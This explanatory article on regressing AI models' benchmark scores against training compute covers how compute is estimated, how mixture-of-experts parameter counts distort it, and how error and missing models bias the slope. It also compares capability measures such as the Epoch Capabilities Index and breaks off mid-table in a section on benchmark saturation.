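# Regressing AI capability on training compute across developers and countries

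## What the regression asks

Regressing capability on training compute is a statistical method for comparing AI models. A researcher collects models from many developers, estimates how much computation went into training each one, and fits a line relating that amount to the models' test scores. The line shows the capability that models usually reach with a given amount of computation. Researchers are often most interested in how far individual models fall above or below the line, since these differences may reflect better methods, better data or training on the test questions.

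Researchers use the method to judge whether one company gets more capability out of its chips than another. They also use it to ask whether Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips than American developers, trail by as much as the shortage would suggest.

### Compute, benchmarks and the logarithm

Most of the models are language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. Each contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The count usually covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments.

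*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a common approximation for training compute. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

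Researchers usually judge a model's capability by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A score is only an indicator of ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers often report scores as if they were the ability itself, although leaked questions and wrongly marked answers can distort them.

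Researchers plot these scores against the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same distance on the horizontal axis. One reason is that compute varies widely between models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models, and those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. On a linear axis, nearly all the models would be crowded at the left-hand edge.

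The other reason is that the benefit of extra compute depends on the proportion by which compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, a penalty that grows as its predictions of text get worse. They found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, provided the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Multiplying compute by ten cut the loss by about 11% anywhere in the tested range. An extra 10²⁴ FLOP would greatly improve a small model but make almost no difference to a very large one.

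Benchmark scores have followed a similar pattern over part of their range. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, which is the slope of the line. Below that level, most models did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they misread the format of the questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the slope was about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

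### A line through four models

Suppose that two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, each train a small model and a large one and test them on the same benchmark.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Score on the fitted line | Residual | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Small | 10²⁴ | 42% | 36% | +6 points | 3.2 |
| Alder Large | 10²⁵ | 54% | 48% | +6 points | 3.2 |
| Birch Small | 10²⁴ | 30% | 36% | −6 points | 0.32 |
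| Birch Large | 10²⁵ | 42% | 48% | −6 points | 0.32 |

The best-fit line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to these four points, passes through 36% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 48% at 10²⁵. Its slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same as Denain's figure for GPQA Diamond. A model's residual is its actual score minus the line's value at the same compute. For Alder Large that is 54 − 48, or +6 points.

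A 6-point residual is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark, so researchers often convert residuals to compute multipliers. This line rises 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 6-point gain takes 10^(6/12), or about 3.2, times as much compute. Alder Large therefore performs like a typical model with about 3.2 times its compute, and Birch Large like a typical model with about a third of its compute.

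At equal compute the two labs stand 12 points apart, which is worth a full factor of ten. The table shows this directly: Alder Small matches Birch Large on a tenth of the compute. A gap of this kind between one developer's models and those of a baseline group, at equal compute and release period, is a developer effect. (Points add where multipliers multiply, so two residuals of 6 points make 12, and 3.2 × 3.2 makes roughly 10.)

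The multiplier depends on the slope as well as the residual. If the line rose by 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 6 points would correspond to a multiplier of only 2.3. The multiplier is also hypothetical, since nobody trained a version of Alder Large with more compute.

The arithmetic also doesn't show why Alder does better. Its engineers may be more skilled, or its training text may be cleaner. It may have trained its models on the outputs of a stronger one, or on questions much like those in the test. The compute figures could be wrong. Some of the gap could be chance, because most scores in the data that Epoch AI, a research institute, published for GPQA Diamond carry an uncertainty of roughly two to four points.

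Release dates matter too. In the same data, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, from July 2024, scored 45% with 7.9 × 10²⁴. GPT-4's compute is uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range for it, 8.2 × 10²⁴, is above the Llama figure. Newer models generally do better with less compute. Across many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If Alder's models had come out a year after Birch's, this general progress would account for a factor of six in Alder's apparent tenfold advantage, leaving a factor of about 1.7 for Alder's own contribution.

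### From scaling laws to comparisons between developers

The method grew out of research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, varying one factor at a time. When they plotted loss against parameters, data or compute on logarithmic axes, the results fell close to straight lines. A model's internal shape mattered much less. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, with the number of parameters fixed, affected the loss only slightly. Findings like this made it reasonable to describe a model by its scale and ignore most of its design.

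How a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens turned out to matter more than that. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which understated how well models could perform with less data.

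Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule at full scale. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On a plot of score against compute, Chinchilla sits 7.6 points directly above Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues took the result as confirmation of their rule. However, they had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), how text was split into tokens and the mix of training data, so the division of compute may not explain all of the difference.

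In both of these projects, a single team controlled the training. Comparing developers means working with models that other people trained. Benchmark scores are easier to compare across these models than loss, which depends on how each developer splits text into tokens. In 2024, the researcher David Owen fitted benchmark scores to compute using publicly available models from several families, or sets of related models in different sizes. According to Kearns, Owen got the most accurate predictions from a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off near 0% and 100%. A straight line like the one for Alder and Birch would pass 100% if extended far enough.

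Pooling families in this way is difficult because some turn compute into performance more efficiently than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) modeled this difference in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered benchmark results for 77 models in 21 families and looked for a few underlying dimensions that could reproduce the whole table of scores. One dimension, close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. Within families that had a consistent training recipe, the main dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), with a different line for each family. Ruan and colleagues proposed that all the families share the same space of capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into those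 capabilities.

Later regressions estimated that efficiency for each developer. Mertens and colleagues did this by adding separate terms for the developer and the release period to the regression of score on compute. The early models are now of historical interest, but current work still uses the same basic form.

### Two expectations

If compute largely determines capability, and methods spread quickly enough that everyone uses much the same ones, a lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute should have models near the common line. It will then trail its rival by one slope, or 12 points on GPQA Diamond at Denain's rate. If software improves sixfold a year and the lab's own compute stands still, it will need about 15 months to reach its rival's current level, and less if its compute grows.

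Many people who follow US-China competition reason roughly this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". The Council on Foreign Relations has argued that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would help Chinese labs close the gap with the leading American models.

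The rival expectation is that a lab short of compute can make up much of the difference by other means, such as more skilled researchers, better data, or copying, for instance through distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one). Its models would then sit well above the regression line. A residual of +6 points would recover half of the 12-point deficit, and +12 points would erase it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) said that Chinese models were catching up despite the chip restrictions, but that the restrictions might have more effect as training clusters grew. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

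Brookings says Chinese labs are several months or more behind and constrained by compute. Both expectations are consistent with that, but they imply different lags for a given compute shortage, so the slope and the residuals are worth estimating.

Each may also hold for a different class of model. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) to compute. Among smaller models, they found that some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Their sample ends in March 2025 and omits reasoning models, which do extra calculation before they answer, so the finding may not apply to the systems that matter most now.

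The answer bears on US export controls, which have limited Chinese firms' access to advanced chips since 2022. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026) extended the controls to chips that users reach remotely through data centres in third countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that robust enforcement would double the American lead in total compute in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. If the lead in training compute also doubled, Chinese labs would lose a further 3.6 points on the GPQA Diamond line under the first expectation, but perhaps much less under the second.

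## Estimating training compute

A regression on compute needs a training compute figure for every model, but developers often keep it secret, so researchers estimate it from what developers do disclose. Epoch AI keeps the largest public collection of such data, covering more than 3,700 machine learning models, according to its *AI scaling*.

### Counting operations and counting chips

Researchers who know a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on can estimate the number of operations as six times the parameters times the tokens, counting tokens again each time the model goes through them. Researchers who know the hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they wait for data from memory or from one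 another. Utilization is typically 30–50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database.

Epoch AI used the hardware method for iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI had disclosed that training took about 2,500 V100-days, the work that one of Nvidia's V100 chips does in 2,500 days. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization, the total is:

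2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI had to assume both the numerical precision and the hardware utilization. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be about 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Because of such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

### Active and total parameters

Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, those used for a given token, because the rest add no arithmetic for that token.

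Counting all parameters instead of only the active ones greatly raises the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. With all the parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much.

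The hardware method shows that the active parameter count is the right one to use. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, the main phase of learning from text, on Nvidia's H800 chips. An H800 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so those hours could supply at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The active count implies 35% utilization, which is normal, but the total count implies that the chips ran at more than six times their peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak, but the total count would still require about three times as much compute as the chips could supply.

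This check also bears on a controversy about whether DeepSeek misreported its training costs. Epoch AI considered misreporting implausible. The reported hours, parameters and tokens are consistent with each other, although DeepSeek supplied the hours and token count.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 10^25.8 FLOP. Their formula uses "training parameters", without specifying whether these are total or active parameters. Using the total gives 10^25.8 FLOP and using the active count gives 10^24.5, so they almost certainly used the total. This would understate the model's compute efficiency about 18-fold and lower DeepSeek's place in their ranking of developers.

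Counting total rather than active parameters also reverses some comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 used over 50% more compute than Llama 3.1-405B when estimated from its total parameters, but about an eleventh as much when estimated from its active parameters.

The problem has grown as developers have made their models sparser. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) released in June, has a trillion parameters, of which only 35 billion are active, a ratio of about 29. Models with more inactive parameters tend to perform better for the same compute. When a researcher counts only active parameters, that benefit appears in the residual as more efficient use of compute.

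### Uncertain figures and outside guesses

Epoch AI grades its estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative. The true figure should have a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 3 of a Confident estimate, 10 of a Likely one and about 31 of a Speculative one. A Confident estimate rests on details that the developer reported, or on minor assumptions such as the utilization rate. A Speculative one rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for inputs such as training time and hardware. The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and dataset figures, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade suggests.

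Many recent models have no compute estimate. The table shows selected 2025 releases from Epoch AI's data, in which the newest models date from December 2025.

| Developer | Models with a compute estimate (FLOP) | Models without one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10²⁵, Likely) | Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5; Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5; Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 27B (2.3 × 10²⁴, Confident) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash |
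| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10²⁶, Likely); GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵, Speculative); gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10²⁴, Confident) | o3; o4-mini; GPT-4.1; GPT-5.1; GPT-5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶, Likely); Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶, Speculative) | Grok 3 mini |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.8 × 10²⁴, Likely); Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵, Speculative) | Qwen2.5-Max; QwQ-Plus |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (4.0 × 10²⁴, Confident); DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.6 × 10²⁴, Confident) | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
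| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10²⁴, Likely) | |

Most of the models without a compute estimate are closed models from American companies. Developers of open-weight models usually disclose the number of parameters and often the number of training tokens. The only Google DeepMind model here with an estimate is Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model, so the company's result in a regression on these data would be based on Gemma and exclude Gemini.

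Some researchers fill such gaps with guesses made by outsiders. For leading closed models, Mertens and colleagues used figures from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. Thompson (2026) infers a model's size from its price, its benchmark scores, the chips available to the developer, comparisons with open-weight models, and public and private information from the labs. Some of the guesses have been accurate. For example, Thompson put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at three trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive disclosed the same number.

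Other estimates are much less certain. A size of two trillion parameters in Thompson's table means roughly one to three trillion, and estimating compute means multiplying that by a token count that is also uncertain. For GPT-5, LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT-5* gives 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters and about 114 trillion tokens. If all the parameters were active, training would have taken between 2.1 × 10²⁶ and 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The low end is three times Epoch AI's estimate.

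Estimates differ similarly for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which scored highest in the Mertens sample. Mertens and colleagues used LifeArchitect.ai's figures to put its compute at 10^27.6, or 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is about a tenth of that, 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI grades its estimate "Likely", and the higher figure lies just outside the 90% interval for that grade.

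The hardware method favors the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, over the higher one, 4.0 × 10²⁷. xAI's training cluster, Colossus, had more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as Thompson notes, which made it one of the largest of the period. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach the higher estimate, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 less than two years after GPT-4. They would reach the lower estimate in less than four months. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, counting its total parameters could explain much of the gap between the estimates, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its design.

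Conclusions about the frontier depend on which compute estimates are used. Mertens and colleagues report that the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, but with Epoch AI's figures it grew about 470-fold. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, 5,000-fold growth more than accounts for the rise in score on the logit scale they used, while 470-fold growth accounts for about five-sixths of it. Refitting the regression with the lower figure would also change the slope somewhat.

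Using benchmark scores to estimate compute, as Thompson partly does, makes a regression of scores on compute circular. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has also sometimes fitted a curve of scores against compute for known models and used it to infer a new model's compute from its score. Suppose someone did this for Alder Large, the imaginary model that scored 54% with 10^25 FLOP. The fitted line reaches 54% at 10^25.5 FLOP, so the estimate would be about three times too high, and Alder's residual of +6 points would disappear. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude such estimates when they study how benchmark scores depend on compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's closed models, which left 793 of their 809 models.

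### What the final run leaves out

Even an exact figure for the final run covers only part of the compute used to develop a model. Developers first run experiments, and some training runs fail. According to media reports that Epoch AI summarized, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million chip-hours also excludes its earlier research and tests of the model's design. A lab that uses a lot of compute on experiments to find a better training recipe will look more efficient than it is, because the regression includes the resulting gain in capability but leaves out the compute used in the experiments.

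Estimates of a model's training compute can omit the compute used for other models that helped train it. Developers can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, or as its teacher in distillation. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure for V3 includes none of the teacher's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute for training a larger model that wrote its data. A researcher who includes it must also decide how to divide that compute when one teacher has many students.

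The figure may also omit post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or solve problems. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This omission used to matter little, since most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining, according to Epoch AI. But around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more post-training compute productively in reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

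Fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which other people had fine-tuned to make many of the models on their main leaderboard. When they had no token count for the fine-tuning, they gave the fine-tuned model its base model's count. Two models can therefore have the same recorded compute but different scores because of training that the data leave out. An error in a base model's figure also carries over to every model built on it.

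### Why reasoning models break the fit

Reasoning models would still score above the regression line if compute estimates included their post-training. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture as V3, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18% more than V3's. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase, that would raise the GPQA Diamond score by less than one point. But Epoch AI roughly estimated that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. At the same rate, that is equivalent to a 12-point gain, which is the whole gap between Alder and Birch.

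An operation of this kind of post-training can therefore raise scores much more than an operation of pretraining. Reasoning models also do extra computation when they answer, which does not count as training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute. GPT-5 still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with 150 to GPT-4.5's 137.

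A regression that mixes reasoning models with other models will tend to attribute the gain from reasoning to whichever developers released more reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models used to answer. When they added the models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

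### How random errors flatten the slope

Random errors in compute estimates make the fitted line too flat instead of canceling out. Statisticians call this attenuation. Overestimating a model's compute moves its point to the right but not up. Models with overestimated compute therefore collect at the right of the plot, where their scores look low for their estimated compute, while models with underestimated compute collect at the left, where their scores look high.

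If the errors are unrelated to the models' true compute and to their scores, the expected slope is:

fitted slope = true slope × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

Var(true) is the variance of the logarithm of true compute, and var(error) is the variance of the errors in that logarithm. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the Mertens sample, the 1,321-fold range from the 5th to the 95th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 powers of ten, if the distribution is roughly normal. The example below rounds this to 1.

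Suppose every estimate deserves the grade Likely, which means a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.61 powers of ten and a variance of 0.37, so a true slope of 12 points would appear as 12 × 1/1.37, or 8.8 points. The table repeats the calculation for the other grades and shows how the compute multiplier for a 6-point residual changes.

| Quality of the estimates | Standard deviation of the error (powers of ten) | Fitted slope (points per tenfold increase) | Multiplier for a 6-point residual |
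|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Confident | 0.29 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

Poor compute data therefore make extra compute look less valuable and differences between developers look larger. A researcher who knows the variance of the errors can correct the slope by dividing it by the same ratio.

Attenuation is worse among models with similar compute. If the standard deviation of true compute were only 0.5 powers of ten, as it might be among frontier models, errors of the Likely grade would cut the slope from 12 points to 4.8. Adding terms for the developer and release period can also worsen attenuation, because they absorb some of the real variation in compute but often leave much of the error. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope for the larger models of major developers was less than half the slope for the smaller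 ones. Attenuation could explain part of that difference, but so could diminishing returns.

The formula doesn't apply to systematic errors. For example, counting total instead of active parameters overstates training compute for every mixture-of-experts model but not for other models. Whether this makes the regression line steeper or flatter depends on which models are in the sample.

### When models are missing

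Whether a model appears in the data can depend on its score, which can bias the slope. If models were missing at random, the slope would only be less certain. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its criteria for notable models, which include being state of the art or highly cited. A small model that performs unusually well is therefore more likely to be included than a mediocre one. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as known models of that size. This search could easily miss a large model with a poor score.

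To see the effect in the four imaginary models, suppose that nobody documented Birch Small, which had the lowest score, 30%. The only remaining model at 10²⁴ FLOP is then Alder Small, with 42%. The two models at 10²⁵ FLOP still average 48%, so the slope falls from 12 points to 6 per tenfold increase in compute. A 6-point residual now converts to a multiplier of 10 instead of 3.2.

Undisclosed compute for large models can distort the slope in the same way. If the data include Birch Small but Alder keeps the compute of its large model secret, the average score at 10²⁴ is 36% and the only score at 10²⁵ is Birch Large's 42%, so the slope is again 6 points.

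In both cases, a separate term for each lab would restore the slope to 12, because one lab still has two models and all of the scatter comes from the overall difference between labs. But in real data, models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency, so if a developer documents only its best small models, a developer term can't correct for the ones it left out. If a developer discloses too little about any of its models, researchers must either leave it out of the comparison or rely on outside guesses like Thompson's.

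## Choosing a measure of capability

A regression also needs a number for each model's capability. Researchers have used the score on a single benchmark, a hand-weighted average of several benchmarks, and a score on a common scale that a statistical model estimates from many benchmarks. These measures can rank the same models differently, so the choice can affect which developers appear to lie above the regression line.

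Labs rarely publish loss, the measure used in early scaling-law research, although OpenAI and Anthropic both released curves of their loss over time in late 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A regression on loss would therefore miss most of what separates a reasoning model from its base model.

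### One benchmark on a logit scale

The simplest measure is the score on one benchmark, converted to a logit, ln(y/(1−y)), where y is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes about 3. The logit has no upper limit, so a straight line fitted to it cannot predict a score above 100%. The same gain in percentage points also counts for more near either end of the range. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors and adds 0.75 logits, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20.

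Multiple-choice scores need to be corrected for guessing first, because a model that guesses among four options will score about 25%. The usual correction rescales a score y to (y − 0.25)/0.75, so that guessing scores zero. This can change the conclusions. Suppose the test that Alder and Birch took had four options per question. Alder leads by 12 percentage points among both the small models and the large ones. In uncorrected logits, its lead is also nearly constant, at 0.52 and 0.48. After the correction, the lead is 1.41 among the small models and 0.77 among the large ones, so it appears to shrink by almost half as compute grows. The correction doesn't change Alder's tenfold advantage overall, because Alder Small matches Birch Large on any scale.

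Logits also magnify small errors in scores near 100%. An error that raises a score by two points adds 0.08 logits at 50% but 0.53 logits at 95%. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model can't reach 100%, and the differences between the best models may be mostly noise.

A single benchmark may also be unrepresentative. In data that Epoch AI published, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored 35% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Meta's Llama 2-13B, which has about 26 times as many parameters, scored 34%. But across all the benchmarks in the index, the Llama model scored 105 and the Qwen model 85. A regression on GSM8K scores alone would make Alibaba look remarkably efficient, whether the Qwen model's score came from a focus on mathematics or from training for the test.

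### Weights chosen by hand

Averaging several benchmarks reduces this problem. The best-known average is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The version introduced in June gives the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, and 6% to GPQA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that improved from 80% to 90% on GPQA would therefore gain 0.6 points on the index.

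The advantage of this approach is that anyone can see what counts and by how much. But the weights reflect a judgment about which tasks matter, and they don't depend on how well each test separates the models.

The contents change often. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition coding) for version 4.0. By version 4.3, in September 2026, the company had raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers to 45%, partly to prevent gaming. Version 5.0.1 divides the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so a researcher running a regression over several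 years has to use a single version and drop any model that the company never retested on it.

Scores on some components can change even within a version. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, which depends on head-to-head comparisons with other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 1638 in mid-June to 1600 a month later, probably because the set of comparisons had changed.

### A common scale from overlapping tests

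The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the scores themselves to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability, unless the benchmark is so hard that the model gets almost nothing right or so easy that it gets almost everything right. An S-shaped function called the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), has about this form. The model is:

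score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI calls α_b the benchmark's slope, but "steepness" avoids confusion with the slope on compute. The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so applying it to both sides gives:

logit(score) = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

The logit of a single benchmark score is thus a simple case of the same model, with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. ECI combines many benchmarks that differ in difficulty and steepness. For instance, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but a steepness of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model's ECI therefore has to rise by about 35 points to take its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

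Overlapping benchmarks let researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose Alder's two models also take a harder benchmark, along with a new model, Cedar, and that guessing doesn't affect the scores.

| Model | First benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch Small | 30% | not tested | 89 |
| Alder Small | 42% | 10% | 100 (fixed) |
| Alder Large | 54% | 20% | 110 (fixed) |
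| Cedar | not tested | 50% | 127 |

Alder's models are 10 capability points apart by definition. Their scores on the first benchmark differ by 0.48 logits, so 10 points correspond to 0.48 logits there. Birch Small is 0.52 logits below Alder Small, or about 11 points, which puts it at 89. On the harder benchmark, 10 points correspond to 0.81 logits. Cedar is 2.20 logits above Alder Small, or 27 points. Cedar therefore leads Birch Small by 38 points, although the two were not run on the same benchmark. If only one model had been run on both benchmarks, we could not convert logits on one into logits on the other.

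The values of 100 and 110 are arbitrary, but the scale needs two such choices because the scores don't determine its zero or the size of its unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. The Rosetta Stone paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points.

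In the example, four capabilities, two difficulties and two steepness values make eight unknowns. Fixing two leaves six, and the six scores determine them exactly. Rosetta Stone uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which leaves 253 unknowns after fixing two. No set of values could reproduce every score, so the paper chooses the values that give the smallest total squared error. The scores cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The paper leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they add little to the overlap.

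Two indices that use the same method can still be impossible to compare if few results link their benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version of ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*.

ECI suits this kind of regression because it is calculated without information about compute, developer or release date, so any relationship with compute comes from the benchmark scores. There is also some evidence that it captures more than a single test does. The Rosetta Stone paper used ECI-style capability estimates to predict models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with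 an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the logit of GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 for 18 individual benchmarks. A few benchmarks did better, but on very few models.

The distances between scores are harder to defend than their order. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals, like those of IQ, come from modeling assumptions. In the example, Cedar's 27-point lead over Alder Small depends on assuming that benchmark scores follow a sigmoid. A different S-shaped curve would keep Cedar ahead but change the size of its lead, and therefore the size of the residuals.

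### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI's data include three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, a mock version of the AIME high-school competition, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which go up to research-level problems. The ECI values below predate the November 2026 revision.

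| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | | | 117 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | | 126 |
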